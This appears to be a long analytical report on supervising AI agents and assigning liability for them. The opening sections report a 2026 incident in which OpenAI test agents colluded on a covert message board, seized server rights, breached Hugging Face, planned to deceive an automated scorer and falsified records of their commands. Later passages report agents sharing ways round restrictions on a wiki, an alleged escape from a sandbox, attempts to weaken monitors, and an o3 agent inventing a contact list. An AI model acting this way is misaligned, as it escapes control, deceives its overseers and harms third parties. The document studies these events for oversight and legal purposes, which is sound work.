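Suppose a foreman discovers that a worker's job is easy. If the owner knew, he would pay the worker 100 less, so the worker would give the foreman up to 100 to keep quiet. The owner can prevent this by promising the foreman at least 100 for the evidence, and may recover some of the cost by lowering the foreman's basic wage. Tirole's general answer is contracts under which the supervisor never gains by hiding what he knows.

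At OpenAI, every agent on the message board could have acted as a supervisor, because each saw what the others were doing. The AI classifier found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to do it. Some complained on the board instead.

Tirole's model explains why a group with shared knowledge may conceal it, but it assumes that someone pays for the silence. These agents did not bribe each other, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting. A reward would not have helped an agent that had nowhere to report to. OpenAI could give its models a way to contact a person, train them to use it, and plant misconduct in a test to see whether they do.

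The agents' plan for the scorer does not fit the model either. They believed an automated supervisor would read their records, and they tried to deceive it instead of winning it over.

### Investigators who relied on one of the models

Tirole's three parties appear more clearly in the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, each covering one agent's run. Many contained millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. They could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

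These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and produced more than a thousand pages of reports that were often hard to follow. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had hidden a malicious change to Hugging Face's code behind an innocent description. One analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

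An AI supervisor may leave something out because it sees nothing wrong with it, unlike a bribed foreman, who knows what he is hiding. Rewarding the AI for evidence would not correct that. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but expects that to change. Using a model from another developer or having people read a random sample of records in full might reduce the danger.

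Some of the records were also false. The agents had found ways to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained such changes, all of them small and apparently tests. The investigators found no case where an agent had erased a past action from the records, but successful tampering might leave no trace. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two reports may be about different logs.

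### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The investigators could not assess how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

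In other ways OpenAI was cooperative. METR took no payment, and after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data. But the investigators acknowledge that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

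Outsiders therefore have detailed evidence of what the agents did in one week, but depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about the time before and after it. In a company audit, managers would not normally choose which weeks of the accounts the auditors examine.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report shows that the problem had started before July. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on the package server on 12 May. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server.

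A day later a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents went on using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline only after it failed, then replaced it with a clean copy and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

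The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board, this time writing their notes in folder names instead of files. Clearing the server had removed the old messages but had not changed the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents could use the earlier board. If that training had made the model likely to look for a message board, the new agents could do so without remembering the old one.

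This resembles the failure American courts examined in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, where warnings about contamination at an ice cream company allegedly never reached the board. At OpenAI, too, some employees had relevant information, but the people who could act on it either never received it or were not told why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

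OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data were affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after a new alarm about activity in its systems.

OpenAI then blocked the test, locked away the research model and stopped training models derived from it. Its plans include stronger isolation and automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Serious alerts should reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also intends to specify who may stop a test, which might have helped on 27 June.

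OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate in hindsight, about agents that had not disguised their reasoning. In another test after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This suggests that much of the danger came from the unusual conditions, but OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

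### Whether stopping the coordinators ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but do not know what it was. Activity on the board fell sharply.

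The attack continued without them. OpenAI's list of events shows that agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face's servers that afternoon, entered its private network in the evening, and copied its source code shortly after midnight. On 13 July, agents again took control of OpenAI's package server, and a new coordinator was prominent among them. The agents had access to Hugging Face until the company revoked it.

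This is weak evidence about the importance of leaders, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the situation in a sealed simulation, stopping the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others.

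The agents' stored material also outlasted them. The board held programs, credentials and instructions that any newcomer could use. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model regained administrator's rights using material that earlier agents had left on the server. Anyone trying to break up such a group would need to stop its members, remove its shared files and change every stolen credential.

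### The agents on a public wiki

In May and June, a separate group of agents had used a little-visited German-language wiki to ask each other for answers and share ways around their restrictions. The agents had to look up facts online and answer a series of questions, some of them within about a minute, and many were getting questions that others had already answered. OpenAI apparently intended them only to read the internet, but they found a way to post on the wiki. The site collusion.wiki, made by independent researchers, collects about 18,000 of their posts.

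The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI because of the names the agents used, the computers they posted from and visits from addresses registered to OpenAI. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the researchers had no access to the agents' private reasoning. They believe this group was not the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The wiki agents mainly pooled answers and techniques, which required less organisation than the July group's large projects. Their activity also ended differently. OpenAI employees apparently first visited the wiki on 21 June, and posting almost stopped the next day, probably because OpenAI intervened. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about another improvised channel more than two weeks before the July board appeared. collusion.wiki notes that neither of the August reports explicitly mentions the wiki.

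### Disclosures since September

California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November that an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. If that is correct, the new monitoring worked better than the procedure for acting on it, and OpenAI missed the 30-minute standard for pausing, which was then less than four weeks old.

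The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

Financiarul reports that OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security problems. By mid-October, according to the same report, it had suspended training of its most advanced systems. t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) describes two further incidents in which agents tried to weaken the systems that monitored them. Wijk and colleagues had found only rare and weak signs in the July incident's records that agents wanted to hide their conduct from people, as opposed to automated checks. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on automated monitoring, so attempts to disable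 it threaten the main new safeguard.

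## Harm from chains of agents built by different companies

All the agents in the July 2026 attack belonged to OpenAI, so California knew which company to sue. When agents from several companies jointly cause harm, each agent may have done roughly what it should have done.

In an invented case, a paint maker wants to store 400 drums of solvent over a weekend and gives the job to a purchasing agent it bought from a company called Alder. Alder's agent finds a freight agent in an online directory, hires it, and sends it the order and the solvent's safety sheet. The freight agent, from a company called Birch, arranges a lorry and calls a third agent, from a company called Cedar, to book warehouse space. Cedar's booking form has fields for the size and weight of the goods and the dates, but none for fire risk, because Cedar designed it for freight clerks, who know that dangerous goods need a different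 form.

Birch's agent answers every question correctly. Cedar's agent puts the drums in an ordinary bay, next to the chargers for the forklift trucks. A drum leaks, a spark ignites the vapour, and the fire destroys furniture worth 900,000 that a dealer had stored nearby.

Alder's agent passed on all the information it had, Birch's agent completed the form, and Cedar's agent found a bay that suited the goods listed on it. No person chose this combination of agents. Srinivasan argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that lawmakers have planned for a simpler case, in which a known developer builds one system and a person decides to use it.

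### Four legal doctrines and the warehouse fire

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The furniture dealer could argue that all three agents were working for the paint maker, but the law does not treat software as an employee, so a court would have to extend the doctrine by analogy. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that the doctrine does not cover contractors, whom courts identify by looking at the contract and at how much control the principal had. The paint maker might still escape liability on this ground, because it gave Birch and Cedar no instructions and did not know that its agent had involved them.

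Product liability lets a victim sue the maker of a defective product, usually without proving carelessness. A company that assembles a product is responsible for the whole of it. Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound part is usually not responsible unless it played a substantial role in the assembly. Srinivasan objects that this assumes someone chose the parts in advance. Alder's agent did something like assembly when it hired Birch's, but Alder may never have heard of Birch or Cedar. A court might also decide that an AI agent is a service, and a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

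To prove negligence, the dealer must show whose carelessness caused the fire. A business can be negligent in selecting an agent or in supervising it. According to Gabison and Xian, the paint maker's choice of Alder's agent raises the question of selection, while that agent's choice of Birch's is more likely to raise the question of supervision. The law requires more supervision where the risks are greater, so an agent that orders materials for a public library needs more than one that books a holiday, and one that arranges solvent storage presumably needs a good deal. But a manager who approved the booking would have seen a correctly completed form, and might not have noticed the missing question either. Cedar's lawyers could argue that nobody foresaw an AI agent using a form meant for clerks, although this argument will weaken as such agents become common.

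Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Gabison and Xian expect that some courts may do the same with AI systems too opaque to explain. Traditionally, though, the defendant must have controlled whatever did the damage, and nobody controls the whole chain when different companies build the agents in it.

The dealer could also sue all the companies as joint wrongdoers, whose separate faults combined to cause one harm. Srinivasan doubts that a victim could show what each developer contributed, because most systems do not record what one agent passed to another. Gabison and Xian note that courts tend to hold each party liable for the full harm when they cannot separate the causes. The dealer would then not have to divide up the blame, but in a negligence case would still have to show that each defendant was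 at fault.

### Why splitting the loss weakens care

Suppose Cedar could have prevented the fire by spending 200,000 to have its system check all goods against a register of dangerous substances, and that nobody else could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that a fire is certain without the check.

If Cedar must pay the whole 900,000 loss, it buys the 200,000 check. If a court instead divides the loss equally among the paint maker, Alder, Birch, Cedar and the warehouse owner, each pays 180,000. Cedar then saves 20,000 by not buying the check, and the five firms together lose 700,000 more than they had to.

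In general, a firm that bears a share s of a loss L will spend c on preventing it only if

c ≤ s × L.

With four firms, Cedar's share would be 225,000 and it would buy the check. With a fifth defendant, it would not, even if that firm had nothing to do with the fire. Members of Holmström's team held back effort for the same reason.

The other four firms could pay Cedar to install the check. They stand to lose 720,000 between them, and Cedar would agree for a little over 20,000. Gabison and Xian recommend that AI providers and users divide liability by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. But companies can bargain beforehand only with companies they know about, and Alder may not have known that Cedar existed until after the fire. Each of the four would also prefer to let the other three pay.

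A court could instead put the whole loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, a rule that Gabison and Xian take from the economic analysis of law. That would give Cedar the right incentive, but the court would first have to establish that Cedar was that party. Making the orchestrator's developer pay for everything would be simpler, but Gabison and Xian object that this gives sub-agent developers no reason to improve their agents.

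### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, which the partners in a DAO may face, the dealer could collect the full amount from one firm, which would then have to seek contributions from the others. The table shows the result if the firms that can pay split the bill equally. In the last row, the other four firms cover what Cedar cannot pay.

| Rule and circumstances | Cedar pays after a fire | Does Cedar buy the check? | Dealer collects after a fire |
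|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar alone is liable and can pay | 900,000 | Yes | 900,000 |
| Each of five firms owes only a fifth, and all can pay | 180,000 | No | 900,000 |
| Each of five firms owes only a fifth, and only Cedar and Alder can pay | 180,000 | No | 360,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and all five can pay | 180,000 | No | 900,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and only Cedar and Alder can pay | 450,000 | Yes | 900,000 |
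| Joint and several liability, and Cedar has only 50,000 | 50,000 | No | 900,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the dealer against defendants who cannot pay, but does little by itself to make Cedar careful. If all five firms can pay and they split the damages equally, Cedar pays the same amount as it would if each firm were liable only for its own share. Cedar takes more care only if the other firms cannot pay, or if the final division is based on fault and a court can establish whose fault it was.

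The rule also has drawbacks. The dealer will probably sue the richest firm, which may have had little to do with the fire. If that firm is Alder, it has a good reason to let its agent hire only insured companies with a sound record. That would make the chain safer but keep out new developers with no record. If Cedar cannot pay a judgment, careful firms pay for its carelessness. The rule also moves the dispute over who did what from the dealer's lawsuit to lawsuits among the defendants, who will need the same evidence to resolve it.

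Gabison and Xian raise the possibility that courts will classify using several agents together as a risky activity, so that even those who took care would be liable. Victims would then not have to prove negligence, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the loss.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred developers and users of AI systems from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted independently. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that they might make this argument if a system misdiagnosed a patient. The Assembly approved the final version of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

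The law, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm, and bars the defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Alder, Birch, Cedar and the paint maker could all be such defendants.

But the law still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Alder cannot defend itself by blaming its agent's autonomy, but it can blame Cedar's form, and Cedar can blame Birch for ignoring the safety sheet. The law removes an important excuse when there is one developer and one user, but in a longer chain each defendant can still blame several other companies.

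California's older rules on joint wrongdoers would help the dealer more. Defendants at fault are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as burned furniture, so the dealer could recover the full amount from any one of them. Under a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

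In a related case, a federal appeals court considered who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026, a judge barred this access while the case continued.

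The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the user was therefore the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

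Alder, Birch and Cedar might argue that their agents were merely the paint maker's tools. The ruling gives that argument limited support, because the judges confined it to the hacking laws and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs under which the furniture dealer would sue. Unlike Comet, the three agents might also run on their developers' own servers and contact one another directly.

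Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider helps its users. A provider that helps enough would count as the one acting, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough. He points out that if Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, its users did, and Amazon might sue them instead. The court worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

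Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. The judges had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and on 20 September the company began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, for breaching them. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

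On 1 December a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the Assistant works differently on those devices, a court could reach a different conclusion about who accessed Amazon's computers.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so developers can be liable for a defective agent even if they were not careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity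 makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

These rules would help a victim of the warehouse fire, but they have two limits. A manufacturer is responsible for another company's component only if it connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to the connection. Courts will have to decide whether Alder consents to Birch's agent by letting its own agent search a directory. The directive also protects only people, not companies, and excludes property that people use only for business. A family whose sofa burned in the next bay could rely on it, but the furniture dealer could not if it is a company.

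The dealer would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

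The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but gives victims no separate right to compensation. It places most duties on providers, who market a system under their own name, and fewer on deployers, who use one in their work. The paint maker would be the deployer of Alder's agent. Alder, Birch and Cedar would each be the provider of one agent, but no one would be the provider of the whole chain.

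The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its parts, specifying the information they must share. Alder could hardly have negotiated such an agreement with a company its agent had just found, and software that books warehouse space is probably not high-risk anyway. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps remaining in the law on AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

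### Which controls disappear between organisations

Companies can also try to prevent such accidents, but their means depend on who runs the other agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined this for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe three tiers, according to the least governance that any two agents in a system have in common:

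- **Singular governance.** One organisation runs every agent and can trust them because it knows where they came from.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary.
- **Open environments.** No central authority exists. Each organisation should distrust unknown agents by default and verify what they do, though some may adopt common standards voluntarily.

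The warehouse chain was an open environment if the directory listed any agent without conditions. For controls that might have prevented or explained the fire, the tiers mean roughly the following:

| Control | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an agent's permissions | One organisation sets them for all agents | Each organisation sets them for its own agents, within the shared rules | Each organisation sets them for its own agents |
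| Require a hazard question on every form | The organisation can order it | The shared rules can require it | Only companies that adopt a common standard include it |
| Keep a record of the whole chain | The organisation can keep it | The shared rules can require every member to contribute | Each company may see only its own part |
| Check the final booking against the original order | The organisation can see both | The members need to share information | The company with the order may not see the booking |
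| Remove a faulty agent | The organisation can shut it down | The members or intermediary can exclude it | Others can only refuse to deal with it |

Reid and colleagues particularly recommend fixed forms for passing information between agents. In their example, a travel agent receives a form with the departure airport left blank, so it stops and asks, whereas an ordinary written request might have led it to guess. The warehouse fire shows the limit of this remedy. If the form has no field for a piece of information, nothing prompts the agent to ask for it, so someone still has to decide which fields to include.

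Having one organisation in charge does not prevent every such failure, as a public experiment called the AI Village showed in 2025. Its operator, AI Digest, asked agents built on models from several companies to organise an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Using models from different companies had not stopped the mistake from spreading, but AI Digest could read everything and eventually ban o3. In an open environment, it could have banned o3 only from its own systems.

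Reid and colleagues write that an organisation moves to a higher tier by deciding to operate there. They also warn that it can misjudge its tier if customers begin to send AI agents to a system it built for humans. The warning describes Cedar better, because it had written its form for clerks and no one at the company decided to open the system to unknown agents. Amazon, by contrast, is trying to set terms for the agents that visit its shop, which would move it from an open environment towards a federated one.

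### Logs and identifiers

A court can assign the loss to the right company only if it knows what happened. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to trace the harm to a single step. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but not show which step was decisive, or there may have been no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help in the first two cases, but in the third, investigators can only attribute the outcome to all the agents together.

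Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, recording the agent involved, its instructions, its output and its developer. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, since a dealer who finds only "freight agent 7" in the log would not know whom to sue. Reid and colleagues want each copy of an agent to have its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. They would also log how each agent interpreted what it received. In the case of the fire, the log would show whether Birch's agent had noticed the warning on the safety sheet but found nowhere to put it, or had never read it.

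Much of the technology already exists or is under development. Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source software project, has published a standard way to record what agents do. The American standards agency NIST began work on identity for AI agents in February 2026. Srinivasan argues that a law requiring companies to use these tools is still missing.

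Her last proposal is a rule for dividing liability. One version would presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This partly answers Gabison and Xian's objection to making that developer pay for everything. Alder could use a log to show that the fault lay in Cedar's form and pass the loss on to Cedar, which would then have a reason to fix the form. Without a log, Alder would probably have to pay.

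There are several objections to relying on records:

- **Accuracy.** A log is only as reliable as whoever keeps it. Agents in the July 2026 incident found ways to falsify records of their own commands, and a company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to record little.
- **Confidentiality.** Handoffs can contain trade secrets and personal data. A complete log of them would be valuable to competitors and thieves.
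- **Ability to pay.** An identifier may lead to a developer with no assets or insurance.
- **Exclusion.** A shop that can identify every agent can also shut out those that compete with its own. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court thought that banning the Assistant "would impair consumer choice".

The first two objections are reasons to let an independent body hold the logs and release them only after an accident. Stock exchanges and brokers already report to a common database, but they are a known group that regulators supervise. AI agents on the open internet are not, so services would have to refuse agents that did not identify themselves or keep records. A few large services could make this requirement effective, which is also why the last objection is serious.

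### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have based a model of AI liability on medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them.

| Category | Risk | Accountable owner? | Example | Treatment |
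|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot that gives business advice | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that ranks emergency patients | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have modified | Mostly tolerated, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless |
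| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight | Kept away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" listing an agent's owner, identity, permissions and capabilities. If nobody can trace a truly autonomous agent to a person, he suggests making the agent itself liable, somewhat like a corporation, and compensating victims from insurance pools or government funds.

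The categories give regulators a simple reason to treat an untraceable agent more strictly than one with a known owner, but they fit single systems better than chains. Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's agents were all Pomeranians, with known owners and routine office tasks, yet their combined actions caused a fire that destroyed part of a warehouse. A regulator could classify the whole chain as dangerous, but it existed only for one booking. An agent's risk also depends on its task, since the same freight agent might book a shipment of chairs one day and solvent the next.

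An agent that is out of its developer's control can still have an owner. Harvard Magazine describes the July 2026 attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner with ample money. A scheme that treated agents as ownerless once their developer lost control of them would reward the developer for losing control.

An insurance pool would ensure that the furniture dealer got paid, but it would divide losses among even more firms than a court would. If a hundred developers contributed equally, the fire would cost Cedar 9,000, so Cedar would have almost no reason to spend 200,000 on preventing it. The pool would have to charge more to developers with unsafe systems, which would require knowing which agents had contributed to past accidents.

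## A proposal to put AI agents inside corporations

A court can hold an AI agent itself liable, as Weinstock suggests for agents that nobody can trace to a person, only if it can identify which agent did the harm and find assets to take from it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for this purpose, owned by people and run by AI agents.

### Thin and thick identity

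The opening example is set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults an OpenAI model and sends out small open models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

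Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link between an AI agent's action and the person behind it. Banks establish a similar link when they check who their customers are. Establishing the link is harder with AI agents, because people who might be liable do not want to be identified, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity.

"Thick identity" means identifying AI agents as distinct actors, each with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because penalizing people does little when they could not have prevented the harm. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, the law punishes the employee and not only Walmart, since the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. Like Walmart, the owner of an AI agent will often be unable to predict what it does, and monitoring its every step would cost more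 than the agent is worth.

A penalty must also fall on the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as one prospers, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes, and the court would have to punish both.

Seventeen copies of a model might share one goal, or each might have the goal of completing the task itself. An agent may also receive new instructions, new memories and even a new underlying model, until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet tell from a model's internal calculations whether its copies share a goal, or whether an agent changed in this way is still the same agent.

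### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues call their proposed company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like any corporation, it could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it appeared in a public record.

The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret number for making digital signatures that others can check but not forge. A valid signature would serve as the A-corp's certificate. Banks and suppliers would accept a payment or contract as the A-corp's only if it carried this certificate, and without it the payment or contract would not legally count as the A-corp's act. A manager with the main key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

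The manager could give other AI agents narrower permissions. One agent might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to buy services for up to $100. Permissions could expire, and the manager could withdraw them. Each signed action would leave a record that investigators could trace through these permissions to the manager and the owner, without having to decide how many agents had taken part.

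In an ordinary company, people can dispute whether an employee had the authority to sign a contract. An A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate agent. If the manager gave the wrong agent too much power, the A-corp would be liable for the result.

Courts could seize the A-corp's assets to compensate victims. The owners would have limited liability, though a court could make them pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, used the A-corp for fraud or given it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly as a way to attract users. They would accept heavier liability for owners if experience showed it was needed.

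A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners, the public keys that let others check its signatures, and the limits on what each of its agents may do. A supplier's computer could check the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser verifies that a website is genuine, and a purchase above the agent's limit would fail.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, both sides of an illegal sale may prefer anonymity, and honest businesses may find it convenient not to ask whether an agent is registered. Under their proposal, the law would eventually require AI agents that act in public to work through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A lighter version would apply only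 to areas such as finance, health care and driving.

For purchases and contracts, this would largely solve the problem of thin identity. After the warehouse fire in the previous section, signed orders would have shown which company's agent hired which, though not who should have asked about fire risk. But many harmful acts need no signature. An agent can guess a router's password without presenting a certificate, as roughly happened in the householder's case. If only signed acts count as the A-corp's, an agent can keep an offence from being attributed to the A-corp by not signing it. Courts would need a further rule, such as one making an A-corp answer for whatever runs on the computers it pays for.

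### Why A-corps are supposed to become coherent

The A-corp is also meant to solve the problem of thick identity, without anyone having to discover what AI agents want. The argument has four steps:

1. AI agents pursue goals, and they need resources to achieve them, above all computing time.
2. An agent that controls an A-corp's resources will share that control only with agents whose goals match its own.
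3. An A-corp whose manager chooses badly will waste its resources and fail.
4. The surviving A-corps will therefore behave like single actors with coherent goals, and will avoid conduct that could cost them damages.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the second step with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy, which holds the key, might let the other copy book only the car to the airport, and extend that permission as its confidence grows. The Copenhagen copy might accept because it can do nothing without an A-corp. Managers could even employ agents with quite different goals by letting them spend a little of the A-corp's money on their own projects in place of wages, since the agents could not own money themselves.

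An AI agent needs computing time but does not need to own it. The agents in the July 2026 incident owned nothing, yet hundreds of them organised an attack using OpenAI's computers and stolen credentials. Arbel and colleagues argue that a model that copied itself to an outside computer would struggle to buy computing time, because lawful sellers would prefer customers they could sue. This would not hinder a model that stole computing time or already had enough from its owner.

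The first step also works better for some goals than for others. An agent that manages a warehouse for years has a reason to protect the A-corp's money, while one that has to book a single flight by Friday loses nothing if a court empties the A-corp's account two years later.

**Sharing control.** A manager can choose agents with matching goals only if it can recognise them. Arbel and colleagues cite evidence that language models can sometimes report their own motives, but they accept that a model may know little about the motives of others. Managers will also be under pressure to delegate before they are sure, because one copy accomplishes much less alone than a thousand agents do together. The July agents took instructions from strangers, but they had no property to lose, so they are poor evidence of how an A-corp's manager would behave.

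Competition removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that break the law. If an A-corp earns 50,000 by cheating and pays 20,000 in damages, it will outlast an honest competitor. An owner can also put new money into a badly run A-corp to keep it alive. Even where competition works as intended, an A-corp may do its worst damage before it fails.

**Response to liability.** The last step requires the AI manager to lose something when the A-corp does. But the owner can take the profits as dividends or close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner will not naturally want the A-corp's money to serve the AI's own goals. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might still find it worthwhile to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it spend some of the money as it chooses.

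That would recreate the problem of a manager with a small stake. The incentive is stronger if the AI's goal is the A-corp's business itself, because a warehouse manager with less money can buy less inventory.

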